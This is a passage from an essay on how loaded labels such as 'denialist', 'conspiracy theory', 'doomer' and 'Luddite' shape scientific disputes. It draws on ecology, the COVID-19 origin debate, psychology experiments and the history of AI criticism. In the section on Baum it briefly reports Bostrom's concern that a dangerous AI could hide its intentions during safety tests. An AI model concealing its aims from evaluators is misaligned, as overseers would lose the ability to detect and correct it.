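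They also questioned whether a consensus existed. In a survey of people who had reviewed papers for the field's main journal, 37% agreed that exotic species are "an unnatural, undesirable component" of the environment and 34% disagreed. The reviewers were deeply divided, but over a different claim from the one Ricciardi and Ryan had made. A biologist can think that introducing species is risky without finding all exotic species undesirable. The survey therefore supports Munro's view that the argument is largely about values, but it isn't evidence against the narrower consensus about risk.

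Guiaşu and Tindale wrote that the two sides were still far apart and that the gap "may, in fact, be widening". They based this judgement on recent publications and did not measure anyone's opinions. They had also been accused themselves, so they were not neutral.

Ricciardi and Ryan had listed the accusation that researchers stoke alarm for financial gain among the signs of denialism. *Conceptual and ethical considerations in invasion science* (Haubrock, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, later warned that competition for funding may encourage invasion scientists to present the problem as never-ending, and that researchers often call a species "invasive" without much evidence. Haubrock and colleagues were describing incentives rather than accusing anyone of greed, and they insisted that invasions are a real problem, but they cited several of the field's critics as people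 worth answering.

Russell may not have changed his mind much, since he and Blackburn had already written in 2017 that values mattered in this debate. If he did, the reason might have been the objections to the label, new research, or his co-authors. The quarrel is also much older than the label. Sagoff and Simberloff were arguing in print in 2000, and Munro and colleagues thought the two sides had made little progress since the 1990s. If the gap widened after 2017, it may have been widening anyway.

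### "Conspiracy theories" about the origin of COVID-19

Scientists have considered two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19. The virus may have passed to people from an animal, or it may have escaped through a research accident. In February 2020, weeks after the virus was identified, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal The Lancet supporting their Chinese colleagues. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" suggesting that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin.

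A conspiracy theory explains an event by a secret plot, and people who use the term usually assume the theory is not worth considering. Some stories circulating at the time did involve a plot, such as the claim that somebody had built the virus as a weapon. A laboratory accident does not require one, although covering it up might. The signatories could have been referring only to theories that alleged a conspiracy, or to every suggestion that the virus came from a laboratory. They named no researchers, but on the second reading the phrase applied to any scientist who took the possibility of an accident seriously.

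The statement's signatories declared no competing interests, but one of them, Peter Daszak, led an organisation that had funded coronavirus research at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began. The Lancet published a fuller disclosure in June 2021. His connection to the laboratory gave critics a reason to distrust the signatories' motives, though it has no bearing on where the virus came from.

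In a letter published in Science in May 2021, 18 scientists wrote that an accidental release and a natural spillover "both remain viable" as explanations for the origin of COVID-19, and that investigators should take both seriously until they had enough data. They were responding partly to a joint study by the World Health Organization and China, which had called a laboratory origin extremely unlikely. They thought the study had not given the two explanations balanced consideration. They did not claim that an accident was more likely.

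Later panels of experts still disagreed about the strength of the evidence. In October 2022 one panel concluded that the virus had probably spread naturally. Danielle Anderson, a virologist on the panel, said that different origins were possible but that the evidence for zoonosis was "overwhelming", according to Health Issues India's *Origins of COVID-19 once again spark debate* (2022). The Lancet's commission on the pandemic, chaired by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, concluded that both hypotheses were viable and that nobody had fully investigated or proved either, as Sachs reports in a summary of *Origins of the Pandemic Webinar*.

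### What 168 experts thought

Until 2024, people on both sides of the debate over the pandemic's origin could claim that most experts agreed with them. John Halstead, a political philosopher who was making a documentary on the subject, said there was "no hard data to back it up", Medical Brief reported. He suggested a survey to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank.

For the survey in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) invited 1,138 experts and got usable answers from 168 of them, in 47 countries. Nearly all were epidemiologists or virologists. Respondents answered anonymously, to protect them from pressure by their institutions or governments. For the same reason, the researchers left out countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia.

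| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Average probability of a natural origin | 77% (median 90%) |
| Average probability of a research-related accident | 21% |
| Experts who thought a natural origin more than 50% likely | about four in five |
| Experts who saw major gaps in what is known about the origin | 51% |
| Experts who saw a need for some more research but no major gaps | 37% |
| Experts who saw no need for more research | 12% |

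The 21% is the average of the experts' estimates, not the share of experts who believed in an accident. Many thought an accident very unlikely, and a minority thought it likely. A quarter of the experts put the probability of a natural origin above 95%. Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly in their estimates, nor did experts from richer and poorer countries.

Most of the experts thought a natural origin more likely, which supports the Lancet signatories. But they gave an accident an average probability of 21%, which counts against treating the idea as a conspiracy theory. Only 15% of the people invited completed the survey, however, and those with strong opinions may have been more or less willing to take part. The survey did not end the argument. Medical Brief reports that some people on social media praised it as important, while others dismissed it as a "fake study".

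Ackerman and colleagues asked these experts only once, four years after the Lancet statement, so their results cannot show whether anyone's opinion had changed. But what prominent scientists were prepared to write in a leading journal had clearly changed by May 2021. Some of them may have become more open to the idea of an accident. Others may have thought it possible all along and kept quiet in 2020, perhaps because the label made them wary of being associated with conspiracy theorists.

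New evidence does seem to have changed the view of at least one of them. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, signed the Science letter calling for an open investigation and then studied the earliest known cases. In 2022 he and his colleagues reported that these cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, and he became a leading advocate of a natural origin. Others looked at the same evidence and were not persuaded.

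### The missing comparisons

Two cases are too few to show that a label made experts hold their positions more firmly or change their minds. In ecology, some experts kept accusing others of denialism, and the two sides still disagreed sharply. In the COVID-19 dispute, scientists discussed the possibility of a laboratory accident more openly a year after others had condemned conspiracy theories. Other differences between the disputes could explain these outcomes. The ecologists were arguing largely about values, which new measurements seldom settle, whereas the virus has a single origin that evidence could reveal. Governments also had far more at stake in the origin of a pandemic than in how ecologists judge species such as the zebra mussel.

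Researchers would need to know what the same experts thought before and after somebody used a label, and what happened in a similar dispute where nobody did, to isolate the label's effect. For COVID-19, they would have needed an anonymous survey before February 2020 and another soon afterwards. Ecology offers a better opportunity, because Ricciardi and Ryan named several arguments within invasion biology that they considered honest scientific debates, including whether it is safe to control pests by releasing their natural enemies. If opinions had moved closer together in those debates but not in the dispute over what they called "denialism", that would be some evidence that the label does harm. The evidence would be weak, because people may reserve the word "denialist" for the disputes that were already the most bitter.

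## What experiments show about the effect of labels on audiences

Researchers can test a label's effect by randomly assigning people to see either the label or a neutral phrase. To test "doomer", for example, they could give two groups the same article about an AI researcher, except that one version calls her a doomer and the other says she thinks AI may cause human extinction. Both groups would then say how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust her.

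As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on how "doomer", "AI denier" or "hype" affects audiences. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on presupposed claims, nouns that describe people, hostile language, and names for opinions, such as "conspiracy theory". Most of the participants were students or members of the public, so the results are better evidence about newspaper readers than about experts.

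### Presupposed claims

A single word can presuppose something. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni, which Loftus (1975) summarises, 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions about it. Half read questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" The others read "Did you see the broken headlight?", which assumes that there was one. When the object was not in the film, about 15% of answers to "the" questions were "yes", compared with about 7% for "a" questions. Most of the students were not misled, and since they answered immediately, some may have been guessing.

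Loftus then tested whether the effect lasts. She showed 150 students another film, which contained no school bus. She asked some of them misleading questions such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" and asked others directly whether they had seen a school bus. A week later, the students who had read the misleading questions gave wrong answers 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those asked directly (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021, *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*). But Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) argue in *Presupposition* that this comparison was unfair, because a question about what the children were doing draws attention away from the bus. People would therefore be more likely to miss the mistake even if presupposition had no effect of its own.

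Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, suspected that leading questions mislead people mainly when they seem to come from nobody in particular. They showed 106 students slides of a car accident and gave some of them questions that presupposed four things not in the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. Some of these students read that the questions came from a lawyer for the driver who had caused the accident. Two days later, all the students said whether they had seen the four things. In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read an account of the accident attributed either to a bystander or to the driver at fault. For some of them, the account mentioned three things that were not in the slides.

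| What the students read | Average errors, first experiment (out of 4) | Average errors, second experiment (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No false details | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| False details from an unnamed source or a bystander | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| False details from the lawyer or the driver at fault | 0.54 | 0.78 |

False details roughly doubled the number of errors when the source had no apparent stake. When the source had a reason to mislead, the students made about as many errors as those who had read no false details. Each group had fewer than 40 students, so a weaker effect may have gone unnoticed.

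If readers treat labels in the same way, they may discount "doomer" from an investor who would lose money under regulation, and "denier" from a campaigner. A reporter who uses either word as shorthand and seems to have no stake could influence them more.

These experiments measured memory for objects rather than agreement with an opinion. Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, came closer to measuring agreement by asking German speakers to rate how persuasive they found advertisements and political statements. In their first experiment, 124 people read advertisements for environmentally friendly products, with or without the word "too". Telling readers that they too can replace plastic bottles presupposes that other people already do. In the second, 83 people read advertisements for medicines with or without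 "again". In the third, 76 people read politicians' statements about equal opportunities that used either verbs such as "know", which presuppose that what follows is true, or verbs such as "believe", which do not.

The presuppositions made a text more persuasive when the preceding sentence had not already given readers the presupposed information. "Too" then raised the rating by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, "again" by 0.33 and verbs like "know" by 0.59. When the preceding sentence had given the information, the advantage disappeared, and in the medicine advertisements it reversed. This fits the theory of accommodation and suggests that the phrase "AI risk deniers" would have the most effect on readers who are new to the subject.

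The effects were small, however, and participants rated how persuasive the texts seemed, which doesn't show that the texts changed their minds. The largest effect is the hardest to interpret, because saying that a minister "knows" something presents it as fact, while saying that she "believes" it presents it as opinion. The two statements therefore differ in more than where they put the claim.

### Less scrutiny or more effort?

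Lombardi Vallauri attributes such results to "shallow processing", meaning that people examine a claim less closely when a speaker treats it as already known. The best-known demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. In another experiment he describes, people took longer to notice that a sentence about a picture was false when the sentence presupposed the false part instead of asserting it.

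Recordings of brain activity suggest that new information is harder to process when a sentence presupposes it than when a sentence asserts it. Lombardi Vallauri and his colleagues found that an electrical response associated with such difficulty was stronger when the information was presupposed. Thoma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tracked readers' eyes. When the information was new, people spent about 3.8 seconds on statements with verbs like "know", which presuppose that what follows is true, and about 2.5 seconds on those with verbs like "believe".

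Lombardi Vallauri thinks both sets of results can be right. On his account, people search their memory for something they are supposed to know, fail to find it, and have to add it. This takes effort, which leaves less for judging whether the claim is true. The explanation is plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet found a way to measure this judging. Until somebody does, he can count both quick and slow reading in favour of his theory, which makes it hard to test.

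Different kinds of presupposition may also have different effects. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues showed 117 Italian speakers lightly edited tweets by politicians and asked after each one whether it had contained a certain piece of information. More than 80% of answers were correct when the tweet stated the information openly, for example that the government had approved a tax bonus, compared with a little over 60% when it presupposed the information with a phrase such as "the approval of the bonus". The verb "continue" had the reverse effect. People were slightly more certain that a ship had landed migrants in the past if the tweet said it "continues" to land them than if the tweet said it had done so and still did.

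Giunta and colleagues tried to fix the flaws in Loftus's comparison. They showed 86 Italian students a cartoon about a cat and played them sentences containing false details, some asserted and some presupposed. The students were worse at noticing the presupposed ones. A week later, false details presupposed in a clause beginning with "when" still misled them more than asserted ones. For details presupposed by phrases such as "the combs", the difference was too small to rule out chance. The comparison used only six sentences per student, and they described details of a cartoon that few people would care about.

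"The AI hype" has the same grammatical form as "the approval of the bonus", so readers may well take in the accusation of exaggeration without noticing that somebody made it. The comparison is looser for "denialist", because none of these experiments used a noun that judges a person.

### Nouns for people

The Effective Altruism Forum post against "doomer" argued that the word turns a conclusion into an identity. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by comparing nouns with other descriptions of the same person. In a study published in 1999, Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told 115 children aged five and seven about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children heard "She is a carrot-eater" and the rest heard "She eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun thought Rose's habit was more stable over time and less likely to change with her circumstances.

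Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found something similar among adults in 2004. Their participants thought a person's preference was stronger and more lasting if a noun described it, as in "a classical-music listener", than if a verb did. People who described their own preferences with nouns also rated those preferences as stronger, so someone who says "I'm an accelerationist" may come to feel more committed than someone who says "I'd like AI to advance faster".

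In 2008 Andrea Carnaghi and colleagues published six studies, with 491 people, that compared nouns with adjectives in Italian and German descriptions of people's religion, drinking habits, sexual orientation and other characteristics. Participants who read that Mark was "a homosexual" drew more stereotyped conclusions about him than those who read that he was "homosexual", and were less ready to think of him as belonging to other categories. In the last study, people who thought that a characteristic was inborn were more likely to choose a noun for it, so seeing someone as unchangeable can lead to the use of a noun as well as result from it. In 2013 Sylvie Graf and colleagues extended this work to nationality and reported that nouns produced more bias against other nations than adjectives did.

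Together these studies make it likely that calling a person a "doomer" leads readers to see her opinion as more fixed than saying "she expects a catastrophe" does. That could discourage them from arguing with her. Only Walton and Banaji's second result bears on whether the label makes her own opinion harder to change. Their participants were describing preferences they had chosen, whereas most people called doomers did not choose the name and many dislike it.

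Evidence that nouns change what people do is weaker still. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that asking Americans about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by about 11 percentage points in a New Jersey election. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with far more people and found no effect. Bryan's team replied that the later elections had been too unimportant for a fair test. Even if they are right, an effect that depends on the election is a poor basis for predicting how a noun would affect people in a dispute about AI.

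### "Conspiracy theory"

Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* found no sign that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people think it less likely. Wood had expected the label to have this effect, since several philosophers and political scientists have said that it discredits a claim whatever the evidence. He asked 150 Americans to rate the likelihood of various claims on a five-point scale. Some were speculative, and others described real events, such as the US government's mind-control experiments. He called the claims "conspiracy theories" for half the participants and "ideas" for the others. The speculative claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The real conspiracies averaged 3.34 as "conspiracy theories" and 3.23 as "ideas", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

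Wood showed 802 Americans a news article about an invented political scandal in Canada, because they might already have made up their minds about a real one. Half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge in Wake of Canadian Election Result". For the other half, the headline began with "Corruption Allegations" instead. The participants then rated how believable the accusations were on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.81 with "conspiracy theories" and 4.89 with "corruption allegations".

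The gap Wood found was a Cohen's *d* of 0.07. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, and Wood's study had an 80% chance of detecting one that size, so a large effect from one headline is very unlikely. Wood suggested this may be because films and television have made conspiracy theories look exciting, or because people now use the term for any suspicion about politicians. His choice of comparison may also have mattered, because "corruption allegations" is hardly neutral.

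Critics of Wood's study thought he had used the phrase "conspiracy theory" too weakly. They surveyed 1,000 Americans about President Kennedy's assassination, using an 11-point scale. People who read a plain statement that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone rated it 6.25 on average. The average was 6.22 when the statement called this a justified "conspiracy theory", with the phrase in quotation marks, and 4.78 when it dismissed the "unjustified belief" as "just another conspiracy theory".

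This drop is large, but the label may not have caused it. The third version also added "unjustified" and "just", and it reversed the question, so people had to disagree with the statement to show that they believed in a plot. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which alone would have lowered the figure. The survey does suggest that contempt expressed in a whole sentence may have a larger effect than a label by itself.

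The critics' other objection, that Wood measured only what people believed when they answered anonymously, is harder to answer. A label might make people unwilling to voice an opinion in public without changing their beliefs, and a survey like his could not detect that.

Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton proposed that people may first find an idea hard to believe and then call it a conspiracy theory, the reverse of the usual explanation. They concluded from four studies that the label is more a consequence of disbelief than a cause of it. Douglas told PsyPost (2022) that researchers still knew little about why and when people use the term.

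If "denialist" works the same way, its spread through a dispute shows that people already disagreed strongly, and it would have spread even if it persuaded nobody. These results support Bentham's view that words that carry a judgment mainly serve people who have already made up their minds.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Experiments comparing "global warming" with "climate change" test milder wording, since neither term insults anybody. They are useful because researchers have repeated them over more than a decade. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports an experiment from the spring of 2009 with 2,267 American members of an online panel. When asked about "climate change", 74.0% thought it was happening, compared with 67.7% when asked about "global warming".

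Republicans accounted for nearly all of this difference. Among them, 60.2% believed in "climate change" but only 44.0% in "global warming". Democrats barely differed, at 86.4% and 86.9%. Using "climate change" instead of "global warming" therefore reduced the gap between the parties from 42.9 to 26.2 percentage points. Schuldt and colleagues suggested that a cold day seems to disprove "warming" but not "change". They also found that most of the conservative think tanks they examined used "global warming" more often on their websites, while most of the liberal ones preferred "climate change". The conservative think tanks did this although Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, had advised his party in 2002 to use "climate change" because he thought it sounded less frightening.

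The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) points out another difference between the two questions. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "changing" and the other whether it had been "going up". Someone who thinks temperatures rise and fall naturally could answer yes to the first and no to the second without being influenced by the names.

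*Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (2014) reports a second American experiment, conducted in 2012 with 2,041 Democrats and Republicans. The term "global warming" again lowered belief among Republicans but not among Democrats. It also made members of both parties less likely to think that scientists agreed. This last finding is the most relevant in this series to denialism, because it concerns whether people perceive a consensus.

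The effect on belief seems to have faded since. In *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"* (2020), Soutter and Mottus announced their methods in advance and put the original questions to 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia between January 2018 and April 2019. They found that 88.8% believed in "climate change" and 88.0% in "global warming", a difference that chance could easily produce. The name made no significant difference among conservatives either, though they still believed less than liberals did. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also found no effect on belief, but people were more inclined to blame natural causes for "climate change" than for "global warming".

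In 2021 researchers telephoned about 30,000 people in 30 European countries and found slightly more belief in the phenomenon when it was called "climate change". But the name had no effect on how much people worried, and right-wing and left-wing respondents reacted to it in much the same way.

The change may have occurred because the words have acquired different associations since 2009, or because people have settled into opinions that wording no longer affects. A name also has little room to increase belief in something when nearly nine in ten people already believe it. A label's effect can apparently disappear within ten years, so an experiment on "doomer" in 2023, when many readers were meeting the word for the first time, might have given a different result from the same experiment in late 2026.

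### Hostile tone

Calling someone a denialist or a doomer is often an insult as well as a description, and experiments on rudeness may be more informative about the labels' effect as insults. The political scientist Diana Mutz showed Americans staged television debates in which the speakers made the same arguments either politely or rudely. In a 2007 article, she reported that viewers who saw a rude exchange in close-up regarded the views they opposed as less legitimate.

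The experiment closest to the AI dispute concerns another unfamiliar technology. Ashley Anderson and colleagues asked 1,183 Americans to read a blog post about the risks and benefits of nanosilver, tiny silver particles used to kill bacteria. The comments underneath were either civil or rude, and some of the rude ones called people who disagreed idiots. The rude comments did not change the average opinion of the risk, but they led people who already disliked nanotechnology to see more danger and people who supported it to see less. In their 2014 article, the researchers called this the "nasty effect".

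This result is the best experimental support for the idea that insults push the two sides of a dispute over technology apart, but the readers were bystanders who saw the comments only once. Because the effect depended on their earlier attitudes and the average did not change, replication is more important here than it would be for a simple difference between two groups. The comments were rude in several ways, so the result does not show what a single word such as "doomer" would do in an otherwise polite article.

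Aggressive language can also reduce an audience's trust in the person who uses it. Lars König and Regina Jucks (2019) showed people a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less and found his information less credible, whether he was introduced as a scientist or as a lobbyist. Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka reported in 2018 that politicians lose approval when they are uncivil, even among their own supporters. A scientist who calls an opponent a denialist may therefore lose some of the audience's trust even if the label is accurate.

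Correcting people's beliefs doesn't usually make them hold those beliefs more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to find such a "backfire effect" in 2010, when some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people. In 2019 they reported that almost none had backfired and that people generally moved towards the facts. These corrections were polite and contained evidence, so the results don't show that insults are harmless.

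### From lay readers to experts

Researchers who disagree about AI risk have different background knowledge from the participants in these experiments. Dodd and Bradshaw thought it obvious that nobody accepts a presupposition they already know to be false. Schuldt and colleagues similarly suggested that Democrats' answers may have stayed the same because their opinions about the climate were already firm. Experts' opinions about their own subject are probably even firmer.

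Knowledge does not protect people completely, as the question about Moses shows. In the 2009 climate experiment, the wording had about the same effect at every level of schooling. But a degree does not make someone a climate scientist, and experts reading about their own field are likely to pay closer attention than people answering a question about the Ark.

Labels can affect how professionals judge individuals. Wood cites studies in which mental health professionals assessed a patient's behaviour differently, usually less favourably, after hearing that the patient had a particular diagnosis. Trainee teachers likewise judged a pupil more harshly if they heard that the pupil had a behavioural disorder. AI researchers often make comparable judgements, such as whose paper to read or whom to invite to a workshop. Hearing someone called a "doomer" or a "denier" could influence those decisions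 without changing the researchers' estimates of the risk. If so, the label would reduce experts' contact with people who disagree with them, and an experiment that measured only opinions about AI would not detect this.

Experts are also often the people being labelled. The participants in these experiments read about strangers who were called conspiracy theorists or carrot-eaters, but were not labelled themselves. An insult to oneself may have stronger effects than an insult to somebody else, and climate scientists and sceptics have told interviewers about their anger at being labelled. Experts have reputations to protect too, so they may avoid saying something that would attract a label, or refuse to concede a point to somebody who has just used one, without changing their private opinion.

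Finally, most of the experiments measured the effect within minutes, and the longest waited a week, whereas AI researchers have heard some of these labels for years. Repetition might strengthen a label by making its presupposition familiar, or weaken it by making the word stale. Experiments that show people a single headline cannot determine which happens.

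## "Hype", "Luddite" and "alarmist" in AI before 2022

People used loaded labels about AI almost from the start, but for about fifty years they argued mainly over whether machines could be intelligent. Whether such machines would be dangerous was not widely discussed until the mid-2010s. By then many AI researchers had seen earlier promises fail, and they distrusted any large claim about the technology, including warnings.

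### Dreyfus and the alchemists

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

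Dreyfus had checked some of the field's claims. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw. Another scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that historians credit the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

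Calling researchers alchemists presupposes that their methods cannot reach their goal, but Dreyfus argued for this at length. He thought human intelligence depends on abilities, such as tolerating ambiguity, that a digital computer lacks because it works through separate, exact steps. He therefore expected such computers to make little progress in chess and none in translating everyday language. Readers could examine these reasons whether or not they liked the comparison. He gave less support for his claims about the researchers' state of mind, for example that early success had "hypnotized" them and that their optimism bordered on "self-delusion".

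Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He called Dreyfus's discussion "irresponsible" and his charges against Simon almost defamatory. He also described arranging for Dreyfus to play a newer chess program, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert answered that Dreyfus had used those programs to draw conclusions about every possible digital computer.

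Papert also objected to how Dreyfus framed the dispute. He thought that asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether computers can play chess came close to begging the question, since some computers play chess to some degree. He also criticized Dreyfus for declaring that the field was stagnating without saying how he would measure progress.

Papert also used labels, writing that anyone who tried to settle mathematical questions about chess programs with general philosophy belonged with "circle-squarers and inventors of perpetual motion machines". Each man was accusing the other side of something like pseudoscience. But both sides also made claims that other people could check, and both were wrong about chess. No computer had become champion by Simon's deadline of 1967, and a digital computer, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997. Digital computers later became able to translate everyday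 language too.

### McDermott's "wishful mnemonics"

A loaded name can also flatter the thing it describes. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his own field for using "wishful mnemonics", his term for names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). The researcher is assuming that the program understands something, which is what they have to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding.

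The test works because a computer runs the program the same way whatever the programmer calls its parts. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

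This is Bentham's fallacy, committed with a word of approval. McDermott thought researchers were more likely to mislead themselves than anyone else. He did not accuse his colleagues of dishonesty, and *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) ends by describing most AI researchers as responsible people.

Mitchell made the same complaint about the tests that researchers used to compare programs, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs scored higher than people on such tests, Microsoft's model had, according to one headline, "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". Mitchell argued that the tests measured only a narrow version of the abilities they were named after, and that programs could often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. She was writing about the systems of 2021, but a test's name can mislead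 people however good the systems become.

Exaggerated promises had also cost the field money. Mitchell describes two "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm collapsed and funding fell. The first was in the 1970s and the second began in the late 1980s. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

These memories help explain why some researchers later disliked talk of dangerous AI. A warning about a machine far more capable than any human implies that somebody may be able to build one, so it can sound like another exaggerated promise. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, for example, wrote in 2018 that large claims attract publicity, investment and regulation, and that when AI fails to live up to them, "Another AI Winter destroys progress".

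### The Luddite Award

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded by nominating them for its annual Luddite Award. In December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominations. The first was for "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The second, which also named Hawking, was for people who wanted to ban "killer robots". Other nominees included states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF's accompanying report described "neo-Luddites" as people who want a world largely free of risk and innovation.

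ITIF (2016) announced in January that, after a month of public voting, the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, asked whether anyone thought Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites, and answered, "No, of course not." He said that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. But he complained that their warnings had encouraged hostility to technology and could frighten governments into cutting support for AI.

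Atkinson therefore applied "Luddite" to people because of the possible effects of what they said, while admitting that it did not describe their views. Michael Mann did the same when he accused climate doomers of "crypto-denialism". The prediction about funding was at least testable. Investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade, which counts against the prediction, although nobody can know how much people would have invested without the warnings.

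Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the "Luddite" charge in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought it an odd label for a group that would include Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Bill Gates, who had all done a great deal to advance technology and had all expressed concern about intelligent machines. He compared the accusation to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a reactor. This is a good answer to the label, since people who build a technology can also want to make it safe. But the comparison works only if advanced AI is dangerous in something like the way a reactor is, which ITIF disputed.

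Gizmodo Australia defended the people who had signed an open letter on AI that year against the charge of opposing innovation, pointing out that they wanted oversight so that society would benefit from the technology. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published on ACM Ubiquity, a blog run by the professional body the Association for Computing Machinery, objected to the whole idea of the award. It called the award "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good, so opposing an innovation is not always a fault.

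A loaded label did not always prevent a reasoned answer. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski called people who worried about superintelligence "alarmists" in a sceptical talk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to his arguments one by one in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI began by setting out what it took his main concern to be.

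### Baum and the "tobacco strategy"

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might one day use doubts about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence) as the tobacco industry had used doubts about whether smoking causes cancer. He wrote two papers on the subject, one about the political use of scepticism and the other about countering misinformation (Baum, 2018).

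In the first, he distinguished "intellectual" scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of a subject, from "politicized" scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. Baum thought AI companies might copy the tobacco industry's strategy to avoid regulation, and gave several reasons why it might work even better for them:

- Many of the experts best placed to judge the risk were building the technology or worked for companies that were.
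- Many AI researchers already doubted that superintelligence was possible, partly because of the AI winters, so companies would not need to pay anyone to say so.
- Nobody could study a machine that did not exist, which made the uncertainty hard to resolve.
- Some of the companies also ran search engines or social networks, and could use them to influence public opinion.

Baum was describing something that might happen. He found no advertising campaigns against the idea of dangerous superintelligence, and few personal attacks. In one, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison between Donald Trump and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to the risk. Etzioni later apologised. Baum did see hints of politicised scepticism among academics protecting their field and among technology executives. He admitted that one suggestion about the motives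 of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, might be conjecture.

Baum's distinction depends on people's motives, which outsiders can seldom check. But he noted that other people could use an honest sceptic's arguments for dishonest purposes. Investigators can therefore examine a company's campaign without calling every scientist it quotes a denialist. Baum also recognised that companies could do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and escape regulation.

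Baum used the word "misinformation" less carefully in the second paper. One of his examples is fair. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, although a survey had found 45 such projects, one of them at Harvard. But Baum also counted claims that researchers might later find to be false. For example, Bostrom feared that a dangerous AI could hide its intentions during safety tests, whereas the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected people to notice the danger in time. Baum wrote that only one of these views could be correct for a given system and that the other would qualify as misinformation, a definition that includes honest scientific mistakes.

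Baum proposed damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and suggested the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of his book *Enlightenment Now*. He cited an experiment in which American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the harm that fact-checkers could do to their reputations. But those letters were about checks on particular statements, while Baum's slogan is about Pinker's understanding of AI as a whole. Baum acknowledged that such criticism could ruin relationships with its targets, make the critic look hostile, and even please people who enjoy being contrarians.

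### From scepticism to "AI risk denialism"

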